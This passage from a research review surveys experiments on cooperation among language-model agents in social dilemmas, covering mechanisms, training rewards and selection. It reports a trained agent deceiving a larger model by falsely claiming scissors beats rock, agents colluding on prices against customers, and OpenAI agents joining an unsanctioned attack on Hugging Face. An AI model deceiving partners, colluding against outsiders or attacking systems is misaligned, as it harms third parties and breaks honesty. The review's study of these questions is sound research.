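The division makes the shares add up to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, GPT-4o earned 0.72 points on average and Claude 1.28. In one step, the formula multiplies the ratio of GPT-4o's share to Claude's by e^(−0.056), which lowers it by about 5%. If the gap in payoffs stayed the same, the ratio would be less than 1% of its original value after 100 of the 1,000 steps that Tewolde and colleagues ran.

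Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. The other models had been earning extra points by exploiting it, and they lost those points as it disappeared. The population's gain fell from 7% to 2% of the maximum.

Selection had the opposite effect when a mechanism was in place, raising the gain from 59% to 99% with repetition, from 70% to 100% with mediators and from 80% to almost 100% with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues summarise this as cooperation in 90% to 100% of outcomes. A model that defects under repetition loses its partner's future cooperation, and one that won't delegate faces a mediator that defects against it, so both earn less and become rarer. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because each model's payoff there depends on a whole sequence of different partners.

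A model's early success did not always last. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, after the mix of models around it had changed.

In these simulations, the models' shares of the population change, but the models themselves don't learn. By the end, the less successful ones have nearly disappeared, so the final figures describe a population of models that cooperate well with each other and with their own copies. These figures don't show that a permanently mixed population, in which different companies keep using different models, would cooperate as fully.

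### The most cooperative model did worst

The next table shows how much each model earned in the original, evenly mixed population, on the same scale.

| Model | No mechanism | Reputation, extended | Reputation, simple | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 8.5 | 14.6 | 28.4 | 62.7 | 86.8 | 105.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13.3 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 65.0 | 85.3 | 113.8 |
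| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1 | 27.3 | 37.5 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3 | 28.1 | 32.5 | 58.8 | 76.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9.0 | 31.5 | 39.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | −13.2 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 24.3 | 45.0 |

GPT-4o, the most cooperative model at baseline, earned the least both without a mechanism and with repetition, mediators or contracts. Its baseline score was below zero because the other models exploited it so often that it would have been better off if everyone had defected. With a mediator, it only had to delegate in order to cooperate, but it did not delegate consistently. Its willingness to cooperate in a single round did not help it choose cooperation when cooperating was also in its own interest. It did better with reputation, where its average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was the highest of the six models.

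Gemini performed about equally well with and without reasoning, even though without reasoning it had to design contracts and mediators without writing out any intermediate steps. The differences in the table are small compared with the variation between games, and they don't consistently favour either setting. Differences between models were much larger, and the oldest model came last, so general capability seems to matter more here than thinking before a decision. However, Gemini was the only model tested both ways.

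These scores measure how much a model earned, not how much it cooperated. A score above 100 means that the model earned more than it would have under full cooperation, at another player's expense. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned an average of 1.78 points, although full cooperation would have given everyone 1.5. Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, but its score varied so widely between repetitions that a few agreements that lost it points could explain the low average.

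Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning. The most common justifications were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. Conformity to a social norm and concern about unequal outcomes almost never appeared. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm partly because they believe others think they ought to. By that standard, the models were cooperating without a social norm, which is unsurprising because they were instructed to maximise their own points.

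### Why reputation fell behind

In the first round, before any player had a record, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut its partner 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Many players therefore entered the second round with a record of defection. Models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round.

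Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Reciprocity never appeared as a justification in their reasoning, and 58% of that reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, a far higher share than with any other mechanism.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents can see what some mechanisms change more easily than others. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a player has to interpret a record, predict what the partner will do and decide how to respond. This would explain why the extended record, which should help in theory, did worse than the simple one.

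But the evidence that more information does harm is weak. Most of the difference comes from the trust game. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, results were better with the extended record in two of the five settings.

They also found, to their surprise, that reputation worked better when another round was less likely. With the simple record, the models achieved 54% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round was 70%, and 32% when it was 90%. A selfish player should cooperate more when another round is more likely, because a good reputation is worth more in a longer game. Part of this result may come from how they averaged the payoffs. The average gives early rounds more weight when the chance of another round is lower, so if cooperation declined over time, the average would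 be higher at 70% even if the models behaved identically.

Liu and colleagues found that long records undermined cooperation in repeated games, and they cite an experiment in which people with very long memories also cooperated less. Cooperation in their own games was usually highest with records of up to five rounds, about the length that Tewolde and colleagues used. The length of the record alone is therefore unlikely to explain why reputation did so badly.

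A more important difference may be that the agents voted on mediators and contracts, which let them settle on a single plan before they played. With reputation, each agent had to decide for itself what counted as good behaviour. Tewolde acknowledges this and stresses that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism, so a better-designed reputation system might do much better.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested a system that lets agents share their judgements. Their agents, also told to pursue their own long-term interest, took turns as donor and recipient and never met the same partner twice. A donor could pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor, choosing from five tones that expressed different degrees of approval or disapproval. If γ is how much an agent values the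 next round relative to the current one, selfish agents can sustain cooperation when

γ × b ≥ c

A donor then loses less by helping now than it would if others refused to help it in the next round. As before, universal defection is also an equilibrium. In practice, this gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight models, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the messages, which suggests agents benefit from knowing both what happened and how others judge it.

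Zhu and colleagues also found that reasoning models responded more closely to incentives. They cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them and held back when it would not, whereas chat models often cooperated even when doing so didn't benefit them. Not every chat model did this. In games without gossip, where selfish agents should never help, GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

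The reasoning models in *SODE* were likewise more selective than ordinary ones, cooperating more with partners who had a high public score and less with those who had a low one. *CoopEval* left each agent to interpret the history for itself, whereas a public score already summarises it as a judgement. Reasoning models can evidently use a reputation in that form.

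## Training and selecting agents for cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, and the recent models defected in single rounds whether or not they wrote out any reasoning. The free-riding may therefore have come from this goal, and reasoning may only have helped the models pursue it. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model to pursue different goals, which need not change how well the copies reason. In such experiments, copies rewarded for their own payoffs became greedy, while those rewarded for joint payoffs or for following a moral rule became more cooperative.

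### Why rewarding each agent separately leads to defection

Suppose two agents learn to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by reinforcement learning, each rewarded for its own points. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. If the partner cooperates with probability p, an agent can expect

3p from cooperating, and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting

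Defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, whatever p is, so training makes both agents defect more often. Each adjustment improves an agent's score against the partner it has just faced, but the partner adjusts in the same way, and both agents' payoffs fall towards 1.

In a repeated game, defecting can lose an agent its partner's later cooperation, so training could in principle find something better than mutual defection. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, and training rewarded each agent for its own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, every model at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted down to that level. The models also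 became greedy in two bargaining games. In one, agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including items their partner valued more.

Piche and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, even though that agent is also learning. An agent can learn restraint from the threat of losing its partner's cooperation only if the partner already carries out such threats. Two agents that start without this habit are unlikely to discover its value. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained agents on games of random length, so the fixed number of rounds was probably not the cause.

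The experiment by Piche and colleagues shows that a model can lose its initial cooperativeness, without anyone intending it, if its developer trains it to increase its own payoff among other learning agents. It doesn't show that training a model on mathematics makes it selfish, because the researchers rewarded payoffs in social dilemmas rather than correct answers.

### Rewarding joint payoffs or reciprocity

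Piche and colleagues then changed what training rewarded while keeping the model and the game the same. Their main test was Trust-and-Split, a game in which two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values each at 1, so they have to exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Each then claims a number of coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the agent that values the coins less leaves them all to the other, the average is 50. The roles vary from round to round, so both agents gain from this arrangement over time.

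The table shows the average payoff per round for copies of Qwen-2.5-7B trained in three ways, with the partner's payoff in brackets where the two agents differ.

| What training rewarded | Against an agent trained the same way | Against an agent trained for its own payoff | Against an agent trained for the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.6 (17.5) |
| Joint payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 (50.6) | 49.9 |
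| Reciprocity (Advantage Alignment) | 41.6 | 26.2 (30.0) | 44.9 (37.1) |

The agents in the first two rows were trained with the same learning algorithm and differed only in whether each agent's reward was its own payoff or the sum of both agents' payoffs. Rewarding the sum turned agents that claimed every coin into agents that together earned almost the maximum payoff. Lack of ability therefore can't explain the greedy agents' poor results.

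However, training for the joint payoff can leave agents open to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating raises the players' combined points from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. An agent that maximizes this total should therefore cooperate even with a partner that never does. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned only 17.5 points against greedy ones, less than two greedy agents earn with each other.

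Advantage Alignment, a method introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) for much smaller neural networks, is meant to avoid this. An "advantage" is how much better an agent did from a given round onwards than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner's advantage, A₂:

credit for a move = A₁ + β × γ × A₂ × (sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds)

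Here β sets the weight of the extra term, and γ is a discount factor, which also makes recent rounds count for more in the sum. The sum is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly. Training reinforces moves that benefit the partner in the first case and moves that hurt the partner in the second, so the agent learns to return both good and bad treatment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points out of 3 when playing each other. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, the average fell to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The trained agents punished a greedy partner and resumed cooperating once the partner cooperated. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat also worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games.

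However, these agents took more than an even share from partners that always cooperated. In Trust-and-Split, they scored 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, which pulled the average down to 41.6. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They trained separate agents for each game and did not test them on unfamiliar games. All the games also had only two players, and retaliation is harder to target in a larger group.

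### Learning to exploit a larger model

Without special training, a more capable agent can still be exploited by a weaker one. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to maximize only its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger reasoning model that did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to take advantage of the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and therefore that it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In such exchanges, the larger model reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result.

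Both of these opponents used low reasoning effort, so they might have detected the lie if they had reasoned longer. The learner also had many games to find a weakness in an opponent that never changed. But the same kind of learner could not exploit the agents trained with Advantage Alignment. It learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the most against a partner that retaliates.

### Moral rewards

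A training signal can also depend on how an agent treats its partner. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared three rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own payoff. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, named after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, penalized defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

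The model learned to cooperate from the moral rewards, which could also make it unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Tennant and colleagues instructed the model not to explain its reasoning, so longer deliberation in its answers did not cause the change in its behavior. Reward alone can therefore make a model more or less selfish.

The two moral rewards should differ in how well they protect an agent from exploitation. The utilitarian reward is again the joint payoff, so it favours cooperating even with a defector. The deontological reward doesn't penalise defecting against a defector, so it permits retaliation but, unlike Advantage Alignment, doesn't encourage it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) similarly summarises earlier studies of moral training as showing that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make a model easier for selfish agents to exploit.

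Tennant and colleagues also tested their trained models on four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, which is modest evidence of transfer. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the new games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. The order of the action labels also affected the results, so the model may partly have learned which label to pick.

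Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, extended such training to larger models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an added reward for either moral actions or moral reasoning, as scored by another language model. Both rewards hurt the largest model, whose accuracy on a test of ethical judgement fell from 78% to 66.5%. Singh warns that a reward for reasoning can teach a model to write in moral terms without acting any differently. The partner in training always played tit-for-tat, against which cooperating usually earns a higher score anyway, so cooperation in that game would not show that a model had a moral goal.

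*You Only Align Once* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether cooperation can change independently of reasoning ability. It fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which has a thinking mode, on examples of cooperative behaviour. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark changed by one question out of 1,319, and its score on a programming benchmark did not change. The trained agents also led untrained agents to contribute more in a public goods game, which differed in structure from the dilemma used in training. The untrained agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no trained agents to 73.4 with four, and the first trained agent accounted for about half of that increase.

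The unchanged test scores suggest that a model can become more cooperative without becoming worse at reasoning. They don't show how the trained model would behave if it thought for longer before each move. To find out, an experimenter would have to train one copy of a reasoning model to maximize its own payoff and another to maximize the joint payoff, then vary how long each copy thinks. If the effect of thinking depends on the model's goal, more thinking should make the first copy greedier and the second more cooperative.

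### Ten generations of donors

Developers and users also shape a population of agents by keeping the ones that do well and replacing the rest. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) simulates this with a donation game. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs for twelve rounds, never facing the same partner twice. In each pair, the donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient receives double that amount. The donor sees what the recipient gave the last time it was a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on, up to three steps back.

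After the game, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. Agents pass on advice in their prompts, and the underlying model never changes.

Vallinder and Hughes tested three models. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations on average, groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement, and groups of GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer in all five of their runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, cheap model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were both leading models of 2024, so general capability does not explain the gap between those two.

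Even Claude's success depended on how a run began. Cooperation took hold in the three of its five runs where the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its wealth, but not in the two where it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group's initial generosity has to be above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's agents punished only a handful of times, in 0.06% of encounters, yet their groups grew richer than they had without this option. The threat of punishment may have caused the gain, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain it.

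Selection does not automatically favour cooperation in this game. An agent that receives donations and gives nothing will be among the richest in its group, and so survive, unless others refuse to give to it. In six generations of Claude's most successful run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, but this happened in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. By contrast, the replicator dynamics in *CoopEval* favoured cooperative models once contracts, mediators or repetition made defection unprofitable.

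The strategies may also have drifted without selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each model tends to revise advice in one direction, donations would rise or fall even if the survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out because they had no condition without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one in its own experiment. It also doesn't tell agents the rules of the market, so that they can't plan around them.

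Zhu and colleagues also object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The agents didn't know the number of rounds, so they could not plan to defect at the end. But they did know that only the best-performing half would survive, which gave them a reason to want others to do badly. Cooperation rose in the gossip game that Zhu and colleagues used, which has no fixed end. GPT-4o's decline does not reflect a fixed trait, since it did well in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma with reputation.

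### When cooperation harms outsiders

All these experiments measure only the players' payoffs, but cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group. Suppose two agents set prices for competing shops. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if they both keep prices high. For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means fixing prices, and customers pay more as a result. Training for the joint payoff would encourage the agents to collude, and training for reciprocity would teach them to punish a shop that lowered its prices.

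Vallinder and Hughes give price-fixing as an example of harmful cooperation. They leave open how to produce agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people's laws or interests. A reward for training such agents would have to include the effects on people outside the game, which is harder than adding up the players' scores. Harmful cooperation is also a danger outside simulated markets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI's agents acted together in an unsanctioned attack on another company, Hugging Face.

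## Why the studies disagree

Researchers have compared stronger and weaker reasoning in different games, with different goals and different measures of success. The table lists eight of these comparisons.

| Experiment | What "stronger reasoning" meant | Goal given to agents | Repeated play | Could agents talk? | What the researchers measured | Result with stronger reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
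| Piatti and colleagues, GovSim | More capable models | Own long-run income | Yes | Yes | Survival of the resource | Better |
| Li and Shirado, GPT-4o only | Same model, prompted to reason | None stated | No | No | Contributions to a pot | Much lower |
| Li and Shirado, six games | Reasoning models and thinking modes | None stated | No | No | Giving and punishing | Less giving, and less punishment in most comparisons |
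| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, all models | Reasoning models | None stated | Yes | No | Contributions and sanctions | Lower contributions |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini only | More reasoning effort | None stated | Yes | No | Contributions and sanctions | Higher contributions, lower payoffs |
| Yadav and colleagues | More capable models | Group's revenue | Yes | Yes | Tasks finished | No clear pattern |
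| Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash only | Reasoning on or off | Own total points | With some mechanisms | No | Share of the gain from cooperation | Little difference |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | More reasoning effort | Own electricity supply | Yes | No | Level of a shared reserve | Better for one model of three |

Only GovSim shows a clear improvement across models. It is also the only experiment here that combines a long-term goal, conversation and a resource that can run out. Any of these could explain the improvement, since no two teams ran experiments that differ in only one respect.

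### The same model on both sides

The early findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared GPT-4o with different kinds of models. Piatti and colleagues tested no reasoning models in GovSim, and GPT-4o had the highest survival rate. Li and Shirado, and separately Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, compared it with reasoning models. GPT-4o looked fairly cooperative in all three studies. When van Erven and colleagues later tested reasoning models in GovSim, those models did better than ordinary ones of similar size. A reasoning model may therefore manage a shared resource well and still not contribute to a public good.

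Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and Mrinmaya Sachan worked on both GovSim and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, so the studies don't come from rival research groups either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe their game as the inverse of GovSim, since agents contribute to a common good instead of extracting from one. They raise the possibility that tendencies that hinder cooperation in one setting might help it in the other.

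The same model can cooperate in one study's game and not in another's. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake at once in Curvo and colleagues' runs but contributed more than GPT-4o in the public goods game with sanctions. A habit of naming large numbers could explain both results, since a large number depletes the lake in the first game and adds to the shared pot in the second. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, preserving the lake but rarely contributing in Li and Shirado's single rounds.

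### What selfishness costs in each game

The benefit of thinking ahead also differs greatly between the two settings. The next table compares an agent's incentives in GovSim's fishing version and in the seven-player public goods game, before any rewards or punishments. Neither team published this comparison, which comes from simple arithmetic on the games' rules.

| | GovSim lake, five agents | Public goods game, seven agents |
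|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each agent if all cooperate | 120 tons over 12 months | 52 tokens per round |
| Payoff to each agent if all take everything or contribute nothing | 20 tons, all in the first month | 40 tokens per round |
| One agent's gain from taking or keeping one more unit | 0.6 tons, if all five then help refill the lake | 0.77 tokens |
| Cost to each of the others | 0.4 tons | 0.23 tokens |
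| Change in the group's total | −1 ton | −0.6 tokens |

Suppose one agent takes 11 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 each. The remaining 49 tons double to 98. The group must leave 50 tons the next month for the lake to refill, so it can take 48 tons instead of 50. If all five share this cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The agent that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead, but the group has lost a ton.

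In the public goods game, an agent that keeps a token gains 0.77, because contributing it would have returned only 0.23. Each of the other six agents loses 0.23. In both games, a selfish agent has an incentive to take a little more than its share, so GovSim is a social dilemma even though no agent gains from emptying the lake.

The games differ most in what happens if the group doesn't respond when an agent takes more than its share. A withheld token reduces the group's total payoff by 0.6 tokens once, and everyone receives a new endowment in the next round. In the lake, the shortfall doubles every month. If one agent takes an extra ton once and all five otherwise keep taking 10 tons, the stock at the start of each month goes from 100 to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and then 36, and the seventh harvest empties the lake. Each agent ends up with about 67 tons instead of 120.

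A GovSim group can destroy its resource through a small error that nobody corrects, so better arithmetic directly improves its chances of avoiding collapse. An agent that thinks ahead also has a strong selfish reason to prevent collapse, because emptying the lake at once leaves everyone with a sixth of what they could have had. In the public goods game, by contrast, everyone still gets more than three quarters of the cooperative payoff if they all free-ride. Thinking ahead in that game favours contributing only if an agent expects the others to reward it for doing so or to respond to free-riding.

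### When agents must calculate how much to take

One explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps an agent work out how much restraint a shared resource needs. If so, stronger models should manage shared resources better, and weaker ones should improve when told how much restraint is needed. Reasoning should matter little where the cooperative choice is obvious.

In GovSim, survival improved with model capability, and GPT-4o preserved the resource in every run once it was given a sentence stating the sustainable catch. In de Melo and colleagues' harmony game, where cooperating always earns a player more, reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly and older models did not. Thinking mode also helped groups in the harshest version of Rehm's shrinking lake, although one model did much worse with it.

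But being able to calculate the limit was not always enough. Piatti and colleagues report that models deciding alone chose a sustainable harvest at most 30% of the time. They take this as evidence that successful groups also relied on conversation, though GPT-4o's agents sustained the lake's fish stock without talking.

Miscalculation is a weaker explanation for how the agents playing king behaved in Borah's study. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every test question, but as king it took nearly everything the others had left. More reasoning effort also made no clear difference to how two of the three models used the shared electricity reserve.

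This explanation fits the evidence less well outside commons games. GPT-4o contributed far less often in a one-round public goods game when it wrote out its reasoning, although it never had to work out what the cooperative choice was. Calculation may even have caused the drop, by showing that a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back.

It also can't account for o3's failure to share information in Yadav and colleagues' game, where agents had almost nothing to calculate.

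### When the textbook answer is selfish

Game theory's standard answer to a one-round public goods game is to contribute nothing. A model that reasons for longer may be more likely to reach this answer, either by comparing payoffs or by recognising the game from its training data. In their early preprint, Li and Shirado didn't tell the agents that the ten-round game was repeated, partly because the models might have learned from published research that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games.

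If reasoning helps models find the textbook answer, it should reduce cooperation in single-round games but increase it where the standard analysis favours cooperating. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, as predicted, reasoning sharply reduced cooperation when agents had no memory, but agents that reasoned almost always cooperated once they remembered a single round. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip game also followed the incentives.

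Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clear exception, since it still cooperated in nearly all of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with thinking on. The prompt left open whether there would be more rounds, which may be why Claude cooperated, but o1 and Qwen3-30B had the same information and mostly or always kept their points.

Some reasoning models also made choices that no purely selfish player would make in a single round. OpenAI's o1 gave away almost half of its points on average in the dictator game, and DeepSeek-R1 always paid to punish someone who had harmed a stranger. In the repeated game with sanctions, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort.

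Selfishness, the textbook explanation, is no better at explaining why o3 withheld information, because o3 would have lost nothing by sharing it and its instructions gave it a reason to share.

Models can also defect without reasoning at length. Gemini 3 Flash defected in *CoopEval* even when it had to give only its decision, and DeepSeek-V3 usually withheld its points in Li and Shirado's games. Such models may have learned the selfish answer during training rather than reached it by deliberating.

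### When training and instructions matter more

Differences in training and instructions may therefore matter more than reasoning. If so, models from different developers would differ more than one model does with its thinking on and off, and changing an agent's goal could change its behaviour even when its reasoning ability stays the same.

There is good evidence that agents' cooperation depends on both their training and what they are told. In Affonso's games, cooperation rates differed far more between models than between thinking modes. Piche and colleagues trained copies of one small model to be greedy or generous by changing which payoffs they rewarded. In Rehm's experiment, a short note about sacrifice or self-interest largely determined whether agents voted for their own expulsion.

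Instructions may also explain why GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas for Li and Shirado but only about half the time in *CoopEval*, which told the model to maximise its own points. That instruction follows a standard assumption in game theory that the payoffs include everything a player cares about.

However, in *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think step by step. Both studies included a public goods game in which a contribution returned half its value to the giver, which helps to separate the effect of reasoning from that of the selfish goal. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's games without step-by-step reasoning, in 33% with fifteen steps, and in about 20% of games in *CoopEval*. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore account for most of the gap between the studies, and the selfish goal for a smaller part. The games differed in other ways,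 so this is only a rough estimate.

The drop in GPT-4o's cooperation from 96% to 33% is also the best evidence that training and instructions don't explain all of the disagreement. Li and Shirado kept the model and the payoffs the same, and their prompt for step-by-step reasoning did not give GPT-4o a selfish goal. Qwen3-30B went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating when they turned on its thinking mode. A developer may train that mode separately, so turning it on could switch the model from one trained habit to another. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode.

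Yadav and colleagues gave o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instructions, yet Gemini finished almost five times as many tasks, so the instructions can't explain o3's withholding. Training could explain both this difference and Claude 3.7's steady cooperation, but nobody has identified which part of the training is responsible. Developers disclose little about how they train their models, so "training" can easily become a label for whatever the other explanations don't cover.

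A combination of these explanations fits more of the cases than any one alone. Training and instructions may determine what a model tries to achieve, while reasoning helps it achieve that. A model trying to earn points would then free-ride in a single round but cooperate under a good contract. A model that values cooperation could reason at length and still contribute.

Even this explanation does not account for some results. Thinking made Claude 3.7 less generous in the dictator game, where both the selfish choice and the fair one are obvious. GPT-5, though a strong model, emptied the pool when it played the king and left itself worse off.

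### Weaknesses that the studies share

Most of these experiments have very few independent observations. Piatti and colleagues ran each GovSim setting five times with the models always choosing the most likely next word, so the runs may be more alike than five separate tests would be. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each match-up three times. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials of each game but used a single wording.

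Researchers have tested few models, and more runs of the same models would not fix that. Yadav and colleagues used only eight models to test whether capability predicts cooperation, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues drew all their reasoning models from one company. Some results may also be impossible to check. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025 and warn that companies may since have changed or withdrawn the models.

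Many of the games are famous, so it is hard to tell whether a model's choices reflect a general tendency or an answer memorised from training data. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect the reason is that the game is simple or appears so often in training data. Newer models may also have seen GovSim during training, since Piatti and colleagues published its code and prompts in 2024. A model that recognises a game may behave differently in a situation that has the same payoffs but doesn't look like a game, such as a dispute over office computing time.

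Prompts meant to be neutral can still contain hints about how to behave. Piatti and colleagues tried to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation in GovSim, but their rules include an example of sustainable harvesting, in which five fishermen take 30 of the 90 tons of fish in a lake and the stock returns to 100. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, but the sample history in their prompts lists the agent's rank in each past round, which could suggest that the agents are competing.

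Their alternative prompt, which describes the game as a community project, has the opposite problem because it asks agents to consider what is best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". This hint at a different goal may have contributed to the drop in o1-mini's free-riding.

The main groups in GovSim, in the public goods game with sanctions and in Yadav and colleagues' game each consisted of copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a small bias can ruin the group. If one copy takes slightly too much from a lake, the other four probably will too, and nobody is left to compensate. A group of generous copies never meets a free-rider, so it can look stable even if it has no defense against one. Li and Shirado's mixed groups and the match-ups in *CoopEval* avoid this problem, but they include only two and six models, respectively.

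Researchers also use models' stated reasons to explain the models' choices. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's private thoughts may justify a choice instead of causing it, but they argue that consistent patterns across runs make the thoughts informative. Consistency can't settle whether the thoughts cause the choices, because a model could invent the same justification every time. Changing the incentives, as Yadav and colleagues did with their sharing bonus, gives better evidence.

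None of these experiments involved agents doing real work for a company or its customers. Yadav and colleagues expect cooperation to be worse in such work than in their game, because communication would use resources and agents' interests would conflict more. But organisations can give agents clear procedures and correct them when they fail. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, the explicit protocol raised the average output of all eight models.
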